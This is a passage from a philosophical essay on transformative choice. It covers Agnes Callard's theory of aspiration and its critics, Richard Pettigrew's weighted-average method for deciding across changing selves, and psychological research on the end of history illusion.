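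Jane also trusts her teacher, who loves music, but his testimony can give her only the belief that music is good, which is the part of valuing it that she already has. If testimony were her whole reason, she could leave it to him to understand music's value, as small children leave it to their parents and teachers to understand why they go to school. Callard says that aspirants look for mentors because they can't grasp the value alone, but that they still want to grasp it themselves.

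People who manage themselves, on the other hand, know what they want. A smoker may take a drug that reduces his craving, and someone who values her health may join a gym in the hope of coming to like exercise. Callard gave up vegetarianism after visiting relatives in Hungary, where nearly every dish contained meat. She already valued hospitality and thought a good guest enjoys what her hosts serve, so she set out to enjoy meat. She calls this self-cultivation. But when she began a doctorate in classics at Berkeley, she couldn't have said what she hoped to gain beyond "a fulfilling life".

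Competition and pretence could also get Jane through a symphony. She might listen hard to beat the student in the next seat, but if that were her only reason, she would be content once she had beaten him, even if neither of them had heard much. She might also pretend to be moved until she really was. Callard allows that some kinds of pretending play a part in aspiration, but she says that "pretending is different from trying". Someone who is only pretending to enjoy music has no reason to be dissatisfied when the pretence goes well, but Jane does, because she is trying to enjoy it.

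### Reasons and existing motives

If Callard is right, Jane's reason is a counterexample to Bernard Williams's influential claim that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from motives she already has. Williams defined deliberation broadly enough to include imagination. Callard replies that learning to value something new isn't a way of satisfying the values one already has, so even this kind of deliberation can't lead to it.

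Wolfson discusses an example Callard uses to defend this view. Sue and Anne enjoy music to the same slight degree, but Sue is satisfied with that and Anne aspires to appreciate it more. Callard says that Anne has a reason to take a music appreciation class and Sue doesn't. Their enjoyment can't explain the difference, since it is the same. A slight desire for music also doesn't give anyone a reason to strengthen it, because half an hour with the radio would satisfy it. And Anne can't use her slight liking to imagine what a devoted listener hears.

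But Anne is dissatisfied, as Wolfson points out, and that is a motive she has now. She may be curious, having enjoyed music a little and suspected that there was more to it. Or she may think it a failing not to like music and want to live up to a flattering image of herself. Williams could accept that either motive gives her a reason to take the class. Wolfson also asks what the distal side of her reason contributes if the chocolate and the grade are what actually move her.

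### An ordinary desire to improve

Katsafanas makes a more general objection in his 2021 review, part of a symposium on the book in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. He once detested running but wanted to enjoy it. He made himself run because he liked being outside, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. Running became easier, and he began to notice other things he liked about it, such as his control over his own fatigue. In time he came to love running for its own sake. He had good enough reasons to run at every stage, and they changed as he did. He thinks the same could be true of a music student.

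Callard could say that the runner was cultivating himself, like the person who joins a gym for her health. But he also set out to enjoy running itself, and he succeeded. If ordinary motives were enough for him, it isn't obvious why Jane needs a special kind of reason.

Katsafanas thinks it is ordinary for a reason to have two inseparable parts. A skilled athlete wants both to face opponents who might beat him and to win. He could get difficulty alone by putting rocks in his socks, or victory alone by playing against children, but he wants the two together in a good match. We don't need a special theory to explain this. It is also ordinary to be unable to say much about one's goal. People quarrel with their friends without knowing how much of the quarrel comes from jealousy, and we still say that they quarrel intentionally.

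Wolfson thinks Callard exaggerates how little aspirants know. Callard writes in her book that a student who takes up chemistry to understand the structure of matter probably has little more in mind than a toy made of sticks and balls. Wolfson replies that chemists use ball-and-stick models themselves. He complains that Callard speaks of a "partial grasp" of a value but describes people who have no grasp of it now and will have a full one later. He imagines a student who was once moved by a piece of music, then read a critic who had heard more in it than she had, and so knows quite well why she is taking a music class. He also doubts that aspirants acquire as many new values as Callard implies. Someone has to learn to see the grace and precision in a gymnast's routine, but she probably valued grace and precision before.

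Callard anticipated some of this in 2017. She expected a stubborn critic to say that any aspirant with enough appreciation to start must be building on it, as she had built on her own hospitality. She replied that an aspirant rests on that appreciation as someone stands on the mud of a swamp, and admitted that this was only a metaphor. As evidence, she pointed to college students. Many of her own had never heard of philosophy before college, yet some leave loving it. They can't have been shopping for it, because a good shopper knows what she wants before she enters the store. They weren't like small children either, since nobody else could do their learning for them. Katsafanas could answer that each step had its own ordinary reason, such as a course requirement, then an enjoyable lecture, then an argument the student couldn't stop thinking about, and the example doesn't rule this out.

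An ordinary desire to improve does seem enough to explain why Jane turns up to class. The desire is peculiar, though, because she can't yet say what would satisfy it. Suppose Katsafanas describes it as a wish to hear what her musical friends hear. Then whether she has succeeded depends on what they hear, or on what she will hear once she has learned. Callard wanted the distal side of the reason to provide this kind of standard. But if Jane accepts the standard because of something she wants now, her present self still has the authority to begin.

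### Ambition

Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition, which can also involve a large project. Someone who goes to medical school only for a secure career is ambitious, because he already values security and knows what the degree will do for him. He may not know how to get over some hurdle, but he knows why he wants to. An aspirant doesn't fully know why, and Callard writes that his ignorance "runs all the way down".

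She adds that the aspirant needs other people to help her grasp her goal, while the ambitious person may need them only to help him reach it. Wolfson thinks this is a poor test of aspiration. A social climber who learns to talk about wine depends heavily on other people's judgment, because he needs to know whether he sounds convincing, but the blind blues singer Paul Pena taught himself Tuvan throat singing and the Tuvan language. Jane's attitude to an empty grade is a better test. The social climber would happily take a pill that made him sound like an expert but left the taste of wine unchanged, while an aspiring wine lover would refuse it.

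Callard's first extended example is Alcibiades, the young politician in Plato's *Symposium*, who feels ashamed of his life whenever he is with Socrates and goes back to living the same way as soon as he leaves. In a 2018 interview for Conversations with Tyler, she describes him as "slipping away from Socrates towards ambition" and says that Plato holds him responsible for it. Wolfson doubts that Alcibiades ever aspired to philosophy. By his own account, Alcibiades hoped to get Socrates' wisdom in exchange for sex, and he sulked when Socrates proposed that they think things through together. He had accepted an argument that his life was bad but had acquired no taste for the alternative.

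### Two standpoints at once

Alcibiades wants two lives that he can't lead together. Jane faces a smaller version of the same problem on a Friday evening, when she must choose between the symphony and the cinema. If she loved both, she would only need to decide which she would enjoy more that night. But she is trying to change how she sees such evenings. The table gives invented utilities for the outlook she is leaving and the one she hopes to acquire.

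| | The symphony | The film |
|---|---|---|
| Jane's old outlook | 2 | 7 |
| The outlook she is working towards | 8 | 4 |

Callard calls this an intrinsic conflict. Jane can't settle it by weighing the two evenings, because she would have to weigh them from one outlook or the other, and each outlook already favors a different evening. Another of Callard's examples is a wife whose love for her husband is mixed with spite. His good news pleases her when she feels loving and irritates her when she feels bitter, and she has no third point of view from which to decide how much love and how much spite he deserves.

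Frankfurt would tell Jane to identify with one of her desires, as the unwilling addict does, and to fight the other as foreign. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book, says that an aspirant can do neither. Jane doesn't have enough of a music lover's outlook to call it her own, and she can't treat her boredom as foreign, since symphonies really do bore her. The addict already values being free of the drug, whereas Jane would be taking sides with a value she hasn't yet acquired.

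Callard argues that people resolve such conflicts by aspiring. Jane chooses the symphony often enough, and attentively enough, for her old outlook to lose its hold. But she also needs a reason to move in that direction and not the other. The bitter wife could work at loving her husband or at killing off what remains of her love. Callard admits in her conclusion that she hasn't explained how people arrive at a direction. Wolfson thinks this gap is much more serious than she realizes, because that part of the book was meant to show that aspiration resolves the conflict.

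He seems to be right. Callard could say that love is worth acquiring and spite isn't, which is plausible in the case of the marriage. That answer would not help Giang, who is torn between seriousness and frivolity, since both have some merit.

### How a person can create a new self

Callard's view of the later self's authority comes from her answer to a puzzle she adapts from Galen Strawson. Suppose Jane comes to love music. If that love follows from what she already valued, she has worked out the implications of who she already was and hasn't created anything new. If it doesn't, it happened to her, and she can't claim it as her own work.

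Jane might try to create the value by approving of it. But if she asks whether one of her values is worth having, she will either use that value in judging, which biases the answer, or judge as someone who lacks it, and that person isn't Jane. She could ask instead whether her values fit together. A woman with feminist values may conclude that she ought to care about a kind of political activism that doesn't interest her. Callard points out that this woman has learned something about what she should value but still doesn't value it.

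She might then try to change herself to fit that conclusion. Several philosophers describe people shaping themselves in roughly this way. Jean Hampton gives the example of a girl deciding whether to take up the harsh training of a figure skater. On Hampton's view, the girl authors herself if she chooses by what she herself wants. Callard thinks this kind of change is real but amounts to self-cultivation, because the girl's present wants determine what she should become.

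In all these accounts the earlier self has the authority, but Callard gives it to the later self. The aspirant "looks up to that self, tries to understand her", and corrects her own efforts as her understanding improves, rather than designing the self she will become. Callard denies that this requires the future to cause the past. Jane's present desires and efforts bring about the music lover she becomes, and the later self provides only the standard by which they succeed or fail. Similarly, a beginner's mistakes in French are mistakes by the standard of the fluent speaker she hopes to become, although that speaker doesn't yet exist and causes none of them.

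The later self therefore has authority over the aspirant only if it is the self she was trying to become. Wolfson mentions a medical student who sets out to help people and, after years among well-paid doctors, cares more about her income. On Callard's account, the student answers to the doctor she was trying to become, not to the one she became. Parfit's Russian likewise doesn't answer to his later self, because he never aspired to a wealthy landowner's outlook. The later self's standard also doesn't establish that the aspirant should have begun. Jane's efforts may fall short of what a music lover would hear, but it doesn't follow that she should spend her evenings on music rather than with her friends.

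Failure makes the idea harder to apply. Callard calls her own career as a classicist, which she left for philosophy, "brief and doomed". The classicist she was trying to become never existed, yet some of her translations were surely better than others, and she had begun to see what was good about the work. The standard for judging them must have come from classics itself, or from the people who already understood its value. College students are a purer case, since many don't know at the start which subject they will come to love. Callard compares them to an unfinished suit, which has no size until the tailor cuts it and so shouldn't be called one size fits all.

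So the later self seems to have authority because she can see something worth valuing, not because she is later. Callard more or less accepts this. In the 2017 article she assumes that all the changes she discusses are for the better, and cites an argument in her book that the distinction between aspiration and self-cultivation makes sense only for such changes. Her assumption is much weaker than the objectivism Pettigrew rejects, since she needs only some things, such as music, to be worth learning to love.

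### The recruit who thinks she is aspiring

A young woman who joins a cult can sound very like Jane. She senses that its members have understood something important, though she can't say what. She finds the meetings tedious and blames herself. She wants the older members to tell her whether she is making progress, and she would refuse any shortcut that gave her their standing without their insight.

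Callard's view of a similar case implies that the cult recruit isn't aspiring. She denies that anyone can aspire to be a gangster, because that life has no value for a person to come to grasp. Someone who tries to become one must be ambitious for something like money or power. This may be correct as a definition, but it doesn't help the recruit, who would already need to know whether the cult has anything to teach.

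Thomason worries that it also makes the category too respectable. Lemmy Kilmister said in 1975 that his band Motörhead would be "the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world". Its members could work towards that for years, turning up their amplifiers, practising to play faster and making their songs cruder. On Callard's view, they were aspiring only if being the dirtiest band has some value, and many respectable people in 1975 would have said that it didn't. Katsafanas notices that all Callard's aspirants have models who already hold the value, so none of them is trying to appreciate something that nobody else appreciates.

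The aspirant's own feelings are not much help. Thomason imagines taking up yoga and being unable to tell whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so. Her friends can't tell either, and people put pressure on one another to want certain things, such as kale. Looking back may not settle it. Thomason also imagines someone who comes to value mornings without having aspired to. This person starts exercising early because it is the only free time in her day, finds that she works well then, and is surprised when a friend calls her a morning person.

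It is often just as hard to tell whether an honest aspirant is failing. Callard thinks a new aspiration is too tentative for anyone to criticise, but that later another person may rightly encourage the aspirant to keep going or advise her to stop. If Jane is still bored in the tenth week, she may have no ear for music, or she may be a few evenings from beginning to hear what is good in it. Wolfson says he has begun such projects and then realised that he didn't care about any of it. If Jane had that thought, she couldn't be sure whether she had discovered that she didn't care about music or was only losing her resolve.

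Callard adds that perhaps only someone who understands both the value and the person may tell an aspirant to try harder or give up. For the recruit, the people who claim to understand the value are the cult's own members, and they will always tell her to try harder. Callard describes aspirants as needy, self-critical and vulnerable to other people's opinion of them. She means this as praise for their courage in admitting weakness, but cults would like to recruit people with these same traits.

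The people around an aspirant are easier to examine than her feelings. Callard's list of what makes colleges suitable for aspiration also distinguishes them quite well from cults, though she didn't write it for that purpose. A college offers many subjects, along with friendship, sport, religion and politics, and students may move from one to another. Callard went from physics to classics as an undergraduate without feeling that she had started again. Professors have authority only in their own subjects and don't take the place of parents. Callard's best teacher used to answer her remarks with "Another sentence", and she would panic and then find that she had one, whereas a cult recruiter is more likely to tell a student what to say.

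None of this proves a value is real, and a good college can teach a worthless subject. But Jane can find out in her first week whether she is free to drop the class and whether her teacher will listen if she says the symphony is dull.

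## Pettigrew: averaging the values of past, present and future selves

Aneri isn't aspiring to become a conformist, so she still has two sets of values and no basis for choosing between them. Pettigrew thinks she should use both. He treats a person whose values change as a group of selves that must reach one decision, and he asks how best to combine what they want. Voters electing a government and climate scientists pooling their forecasts face a similar problem.

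Pettigrew calls his answer the Aggregate Utility Solution. He had worked it out by July 2018, when he circulated a draft. The book, published in December 2019, uses the same method but changes at least one example.

### The calculation

Aneri begins by listing the states the world might turn out to be in. Each state specifies what happens in her life and what she values at each time in it. She then works out a value for each option:

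1. She uses her present credences to say how likely each state is if she takes the option.
2. For each state, she finds the local utility that each of her selves in that state assigns to what happens there.
3. She gives each self a weight, with the weights in a state adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average of those utilities.
4. She multiplies each state's average by her credence in that state and adds up the results.

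She should choose the option with the highest total. If P(s) is her credence in a state s, U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of her selves in that state, and a₁ to aₙ are their weights, an option's value is the sum, over all states, of:

P(s) × (a₁ × U₁(s) + a₂ × U₂(s) + … + aₙ × Uₙ(s))

The part in brackets is her decision-making utility for that state. She doesn't average credences, because her present ones should already take account of what she expects to believe later.

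Pettigrew's numbers for Aneri are simple, since he assumes she is certain what each job would do to her. She gives police work 3 now and would give it 10 as an officer. She gives conservation work 5 now and would still give it 5 as a conservation officer. He ignores her past selves for the moment. If her present self has weight a, her later self has weight 1 − a:

Police: a × 3 + (1 − a) × 10 = 10 − 7a

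Conservation: a × 5 + (1 − a) × 5 = 5

Police work is better if a, the weight on her present self, is below 5/7, or about 0.71. With equal weights it scores 6.5, so she should join. If her present self gets three quarters of the weight, it scores 4.75, so she shouldn't.

As an officer, Aneri would give conservation work only 1, but the calculation leaves that number out because her officer self doesn't exist in the state where she takes the conservation job. Her present self exists in both states, so its ratings of both jobs count. Bykvist's rule for the marriage case also ignores ratings by selves that wouldn't exist if the option were chosen. Pettigrew says that Bykvist's 2006 paper comes closest to his own project, and Bykvist (2021) reviewed Pettigrew's book for *Mind*.

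These numbers fit Aneri's story badly. In the story, police work would suit her later values only very slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones, but here police work scores 10 and conservation 5. If she would instead give police work 5.5 as an officer, its value is 5.5 − 2.5a, and she should join only if a, her present self's weight, is below 1/5. The case for joining the police is therefore much stronger with Pettigrew's numbers than in his story.

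Her credences matter once she is unsure how she will change. Suppose she is 70% confident that the police would change her values in the way Pettigrew describes, and thinks that otherwise she would go on giving police work 3. With equal weights, it scores 6.5 in one state and 3 in the other:

0.7 × 6.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.45

She should still join, but the limit on her present self's weight has fallen from about 0.71 to about 0.59.

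### Why he averages utilities

It would be simpler to combine the selves' rankings of the options, as an election does. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings meets three conditions at once: the group prefers one option to another whenever every member does, no single member always gets their way, and the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Pettigrew finds the last condition implausible, so he doesn't rest his case on this result. His main complaint is that rankings don't show how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. He gives an example of two groups of three voters choosing between options A and B.

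| | First group: A | First group: B | Second group: A | Second group: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Voter 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Voter 3 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

In both groups, two voters prefer A and one prefers B, so any method that uses only rankings must treat the groups alike. But on average the first group values A more and the second group values B more. Voting also wouldn't help Aneri, since her present self and the officer would each vote for a different job.

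Another shortcut is to let each self calculate every option's expected utility from her own credences, and then average the results. Pettigrew rejects this because people can agree for conflicting reasons. In one of his examples, Maura and Noni can stay at home, which both rate 0, or see a film called *Washington*. Neither knows whether it is a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura would give the biography 3 and the drama −5, and she is 75% confident that it is the biography. Noni's utilities are the reverse, and she is 75% confident that it is the drama. So each gives the outing an expected utility of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1, and both want to go. But whichever film it is, one of them will give it 3 and the other −5, an average of −1. Pettigrew's method, which averages their utilities for each kind of film, therefore favours staying in.

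Pettigrew defends overruling two people who agree with a case about ten miners trapped in one of two shafts as water rises. Blocking the right shaft saves them all, blocking the wrong one kills them all, and blocking neither kills exactly one. One rescuer is certain that the miners are in shaft A and the other is certain they are in shaft B, so both think that leaving the shafts open is not the best option. Someone who trusted the rescuers equally should still leave both open, because that saves nine miners for certain, while blocking either shaft would save only five on average. The rescuers' agreement is superficial because they hold it for conflicting reasons, and Pettigrew thinks a compromise should start from those reasons.

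Pettigrew also argues that the compromise should be a weighted average, because it shouldn't be further from anyone's view than necessary. Suppose three friends score the cinema 3, 8 and 6, and darts 6, 9 and 3. They shouldn't accept 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts as a compromise, because 6 and 4 is closer to all three of their views. Pettigrew measures closeness as ordinary geometric distance, a choice he defends at length. On that measure, any compromise that isn't a weighted average has an alternative that is closer to every member's view, and no weighted average does. The argument doesn't favour any particular weights, since giving one member a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 also passes the test.

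### Putting two selves on one scale

The 3 and the 10 can be averaged only if they measure value on the same scale. Pettigrew credits this point to R. A. Briggs. Giving one self a scale is fairly easy. Aneri picks the best and worst outcomes she can think of and gives them any two numbers, say 100 and 0. If she would be indifferent between a holiday and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, her utility for the holiday is 60. But the choice of 100 and 0 was arbitrary, so nothing yet connects her numbers with the officer's. If the officer's 10 were equal to 5 on Aneri's present scale, police work could never score higher than conservation work.

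One proposal, the zero-one rule, sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining worse things that could happen. Suppose that on some fixed scale Michael's best outcome is 100, a lemon ice cream is 60 and his worst outcome is 0. By the rule, the ice cream has a utility of 0.6. If he then thinks of a torture at −100, the ice cream is 160 points above the bottom of a 200-point range, so its utility rises to 0.8, even though Michael doesn't like ice cream any more than he did before.

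The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing people's utilities by imagining being each of them. For a prospective parent, that requires the kind of imagination that Paul says nobody has. Pettigrew also considers comparing Aneri's present and future utilities by finding two things she will value as much after the change as before, such as eating chocolate ice cream and eating vanilla. But utilities belong primarily to whole outcomes, and each outcome includes her job. As an officer, she will value a life of police work and chocolate ice cream more than she does now, because she will like the police work more. At most, the difference in value between chocolate and vanilla will stay the same for her. That would be like knowing that two thermometers have degrees of the same size without knowing where freezing point falls on either.

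Pettigrew's own solution, which he calls matching intervals, compares a change in utility over time with a difference in utility at one time. Suppose that Aneri, looking back as an officer, judges that her utility for police work in good health has risen by as much as the gap she used to see between that and police work with a bad back. If she used to give these 3 and −4, the gap was 7, so she now gives police work in good health a 10. She might also judge that her utility for conservation work near home has fallen by as much as the gap she used to see between that and the same work two hours away. If she used to give these 5 and 1, she now gives conservation work near home a 1. These two judgments put both selves' utilities on one scale, and the officer's preferences among gambles determine the rest of her utilities.

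Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable to ask of people, since they only have to compare differences and needn't sense the absolute strength of a desire. But the officer is better placed to make these comparisons, because she may remember both sets of values. Aneri needs the answers before she joins, so she would have to estimate them, perhaps by talking to officers who went through the same change.

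### Do past selves count?

Many philosophers would say that Pettigrew is right to ignore Aneri's past. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for a person to decide partly by what he wanted ten years ago. R. M. Hare asked whether a young classical scholar who is offered a job as an engine driver should give any weight to having wanted to be one as a small boy. Blandine has only recently turned from music to physics, and she faces a similar question when friends invite her to join their new band on the day a university offers her a place.

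Pettigrew thinks past selves sometimes deserve weight, but he doesn't rely on the best-known case for this. In that case, Bill has been proud all his adult life of facing death without religion. Now he is dying and terrified, and he wants a priest. If his past values get no weight, he should send for one. Brandt replied that Bill's present desire isn't "ideal" and that he should ignore it. Pettigrew points out that if Bill ignores his present values as well as his past ones, he has nothing left to decide by. He thinks a better explanation is that Bill's values never changed and he is simply afraid.

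Pettigrew relies on a case about sacrifice, suggesting in *Open for Debate* (2021) that a person may owe her past selves' values some consideration if those selves gave things up to put her where she is now. Suppose Blandine worked double shifts for years to save money to live on while her band got started, and the savings would now pay for her degree. Even if she should take the place, it seems a little ungrateful to spend the money without considering what it was meant for. Yet she saved it herself, and people can normally change their minds about their own money. To think of it as a debt, she has to see her younger self as a kind of creditor, much as the Russian's wife saw the young man she had married.

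### Giving closer selves more weight

The result depends almost entirely on the weights, and Pettigrew thinks rationality places very few limits on them. He offers considerations that may help a person set them. Most come from Parfit's idea that people should care more about the selves to whom they are more closely connected. Selves can be connected by a sacrifice, as Blandine is to her past self, or by shared memories, beliefs or values.

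Aneri could settle her choice by giving more weight to a later self who shares more of her current values. She would keep her values as a conservation officer but lose some of them in the police. Suppose she therefore gives her later self a weight of a half if she takes the conservation job but only a quarter if she joins the police. With Pettigrew's utilities, police work then scores 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.75, which is less than conservation work scores, so she should take the conservation job.

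She could instead give every self the same weight. Pettigrew denies that rationality requires this, because it would alienate people from their own decisions. If Aneri has forty years of work ahead of her and weights each year's self equally, her present self has a weight of 1/41. Even if as an officer she would value police work at only 5.5, it would then score about 5.4, and she should join because her many conformist future selves outweigh her present one.

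Giving more weight to closer selves also helps with what Pettigrew calls the Stoic Objection. The Stoics advised people to fit their desires to their circumstances, and a method that counts later selves heavily seems to give the same advice. This advice is most troubling when the circumstances are unjust. Suppose a young woman wants to be an engineer in a country that bars women from engineering. She can emigrate, which she would rate 5 both now and later. Or she can enter a school whose graduates are delighted with the life the country allows them, which she rates 1 now and would rate 10 afterwards. With equal weights, the school scores 5.5 and she should enrol. If she gives a later self with such different values a weight of only 0.2, the school scores 2.8 and she should emigrate.

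That is the right answer, but the same weights would give the wrong one if the values were reversed. Another young woman might have grown up believing that women shouldn't study, and a university course would change her mind. Her educated self would have values just as distant from her present ones, so by the same reasoning she should stay at home. The weights protect whatever values a person already has, but they do little to prevent gradual change, because a person who looks only one step ahead always finds a self whose values are close to her own. The would-be engineer might refuse the whole course at the school and still be talked into one term, and then another.

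### Fernando and Fernanda

Fernando's choice about his pension shows how much a decision can depend on the weights. In the 2018 draft, his retired self would rather give the money to his children than to charity. In the book, his retired self would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. The table gives invented utilities for the book's version.

| | Fernando now | Fernando in retirement |
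|---|---|---|
| The money goes to charity | 8 | 3 |
| The money goes on portraits | 4 | 9 |

With equal weights, the portraits score 6.5 and charity scores 5.5. Charity scores higher if the weight of Fernando's present self is above 0.6. In the book, Pettigrew justifies committing the money on the grounds that Fernando is more closely connected to his present self, whose memories and values he shares, than to his retired one.

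Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, replies with the case of Fernanda, who would like to spend the money on portraits now but will want to give it to charity when she retires. Her utilities are those in the table with the columns swapped. The argument from closeness implies that she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it would be at least as reasonable for her to give more weight to her retired self, whose values are morally better.

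Pettigrew could accept this, because he never claims to have listed everything that should affect the weights. But then neither of them can use the calculation to choose until they have decided whose values deserve more weight, which was the question they started with. The change from children to portraits adds to the doubt, because it is easier to agree that Fernando should restrict his future choices when his later wish is vain. This suggests that people are judging the two wishes as well as his closeness to each self. Burri still recommends the book to people who want practical guidance, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

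In another review, David Strohmaier (2021) suggests that higher-order utilities deserve more than the three pages Pettigrew initially gives them, especially since they return in the chapter on closeness of values. Giang's case supports this. On the invented figures used earlier, Giang gives his present life 9 and more time with Gail 4, though he would give the latter 8 once he had values like hers. Any average of 4 and 8 is below 9, so no weights would lead him to see more of her. His wish to be less serious makes no difference unless it has already raised one of these utilities. Pettigrew says he will incorporate what is right about deferring to second-order preferences, but averaging alone doesn't do this.

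### How finely to describe the outcomes

The philosopher Matthias Hild showed that methods like Pettigrew's can give different answers when the same choice is described in more detail. For example, if Maura and Noni describe the outcome of their trip to the cinema simply as seeing *Washington*, each gives it a value of 1, so the average is 1 and they should go. If they distinguish the biography from the drama, the average is −1 and they should stay in.

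Pettigrew replies that priority goes to the level of description that includes everything any of the selves will ever care about, so that further detail would not change anyone's utility. Maura and Noni care which film it is, so they should distinguish the two films. This is reasonable for a couple choosing a film, but a prospective parent would have to include everything that each of his possible later selves might care about. If Ullmann-Margalit is right about big decisions, the parent can't make that list.

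The problem is probably less common for a single person than Pettigrew thinks. In the 2018 draft, he illustrates it with the choice to adopt a girl, Sophie, whose personality he would learn about over ten years while his utilities changed. In the simple description, adopting her is worth 2 and not adopting is worth 1. In the detailed description, he calculates that adopting her is worth 0. But his calculation includes a one in three chance that he will become certain about Sophie's personality and be wrong, a possibility that the rest of his example rules out. With the right probabilities, adopting her is worth 2 in both descriptions.

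The two answers always match if a person knows her own utilities at each time, gives each self a fixed weight, and expects her credences to change only because she learns things. Her present credences then already average over everything her later selves might learn. Maura and Noni get two answers because their credences conflict and neither has learned anything from the other. A person can still get two answers if she expects her opinions to drift without evidence, or if her weights depend on how close each later self turns out to be, as Pettigrew suggests they might.

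### Paying twice

Weights based on closeness can also cost a person money. Decision theorists often require anyone who gives her future less weight to discount it exponentially, reducing the weight by the same proportion for each extra year. But connections between selves needn't weaken at a constant rate. Suppose a woman gives her present self a weight of 1, her self one year ahead 0.7, and her selves ten and eleven years ahead 0.20 and 0.19. The weight barely falls between the last two because by then she expects to have changed about as much as she ever will.

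She owns a ticket that will bring her 100 units of enjoyment in ten years. A trader offers to exchange it, for a small fee, for one that will bring her 120 in eleven years. She values the tickets at 0.20 × 100 = 20 and 0.19 × 120 = 22.8, so she accepts. Ten years later, her old ticket would bring her 100 immediately, while she values the new one at 0.7 × 120 = 84. The trader offers to change it back for another small fee, and she accepts. She has paid twice to end up with the ticket she started with. If each extra year had reduced the weight by the same proportion, she would have preferred the same ticket both times.

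Arif Ahmed (2021), a Cambridge philosopher who reviewed the book for *Economics and Philosophy*, had objected to Parfit's defence of this kind of discounting. Pettigrew develops the objection, then replies that a person can be open to exploitation without being irrational. An analogy with governments makes this plausible. One government may pay to cancel a railway and the next may pay to reinstate it. This wastes the country's money, but each government may have acted sensibly by its own priorities.

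The analogy works only if a person is enough like a country. In his 2021 article, Pettigrew recommends thinking of oneself as a corporate entity made up of different selves, and he cites Hume and one interpretation of the Buddhist doctrine of *anattā*, or non-self, as precedents. Korsgaard would say that the woman with the tickets is a single agent who has wasted two fees. There is also something cold about treating one's later self like a fellow citizen entitled to a fair share of the vote. Most people save for old age because they expect to be old, not to be fair to someone. Pettigrew can reply that the weights allow for this, since people can be much closer to their later selves than to their fellow citizens. But the weights express only how much a later self counts, and Korsgaard objects to counting her as a separate member at all.

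### Who sets the weights?

The present self sets the weights, because she is the only one there to do it. Pettigrew accepts this and describes her as holding power on behalf of all the selves until the next one takes over.

This brings back Moss's challenge that a person's present utilities already include her concern for her later ones. Earlier, Aneri raised police work from 3 to 5 because she cared about being content as an officer. With Pettigrew's utilities, she would get the same 5 by giving her present self a weight of 5/7. If she cared more and raised it to 7, her present self's weight would be 3/7. For any value between 3 and 10, we could describe her either as caring about her later self or as giving that self a share of the decision.

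The descriptions differ only if there are weights that Aneri shouldn't choose. When Pettigrew discusses voting, he rejects any method by which the present self always gets her way. But as Burri notes, the only rational constraint he places on the weights is that they add up to 1, so Aneri isn't irrational if she gives her later self no weight. Pettigrew's 2021 article adds that she has something like a moral duty to give some weight to later selves, because her decision affects them, though she may give her own values "a bit more". So the present self has the authority to decide, limited by a duty that doesn't specify how much weight is enough.

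In Aneri's case, it may not need to. With Pettigrew's numbers, she should still join the police if her present self gets a bit more weight, such as 0.6. But if police work would suit her only slightly better, as in his story, she should become a conservation officer unless her later selves together count for more than four times as much as her present self.

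## How well people can foresee their later values

Aneri's decision depends on whether police work would be worth 10 to her as an officer or only 5.5, and she needs to know which before she joins. Paul and Ullmann-Margalit doubt that people can foresee their later values, but Pettigrew's and Bykvist's methods both require them to. Even someone who chooses by her present values has to guess what will content her later if she cares about that now.

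Psychologists have tested guesses of this kind, mostly by asking people what they will be like in ten years.

### The end of history illusion

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They recruited nearly all of them through the website of a popular television show, and about four in five were women. In the study of values, 2,717 adults rated how important ten basic values, such as hedonism, success and security, were to them. Half then answered again as they would have ten years earlier, and the other half as they expected to answer in ten years. The researchers compared 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories, and so on through the age range, so that each comparison covered the same decade of life.

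People predicted that their values would change less over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered theirs changing over the past ten. The gap narrowed with age but remained among people over 50. The researchers found similar gaps in a study of personality with 7,519 adults and a study of preferences, such as a favourite kind of music or a best friend, with 7,130. They concluded that people at every age think they have recently become the person they will remain, and called this the end of history illusion.

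Christian Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, written for the British Psychological Society, objected that the researchers had not followed anyone over time, so the predictions might have been right and the older people's memories wrong. Quoidbach and his co-authors had checked this for personality, using a survey called Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), which had tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. They measured how closely two sets of scores agreed, with 1 meaning that nothing had changed. The scores from the two MIDUS tests agreed at 0.52. In the researchers' own survey, current and remembered scores agreed at 0.51, and current and predicted scores at 0.65. So people remembered about the right amount of change and predicted too little. But the two surveys used different questionnaires, and the check didn't cover values, which are what Aneri needs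 to know about.

A statistical objection is harder to answer. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to care about tradition two points more in ten years or two points less. Her best single prediction is no change, although her score will move by two points either way. Researchers who compare the sizes of predicted and actual changes will think she underestimated how much she would change, even though she made no mistake. Similarly, if she thinks each of her five favourites has a 40% chance of changing, she should answer "the same" for all five, although on average two will change.

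The researchers partly answered this objection by asking another 1,163 adults how much they had changed "as a person" in the last ten years and how much they would change in the next ten. Someone who doesn't know which way she will change can still answer "a lot", and the gap between reported and predicted change remained. But this version also relies on memory, so none of the paper's studies avoids both objections.

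The paper's practical example is weaker. In a sample of 170, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time, while others would pay $80 to see a concert that week by the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier. As Jarrett points out, the second group knew things the first couldn't, such as whether the band's later albums were any good.

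### Following the same people

In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) recruited 155 American college students to follow for a year, and 203 students to follow for the four months after they finished college. At the start, the students rated their own personality and values and predicted the ratings they would give at the end. At the end, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first answers.

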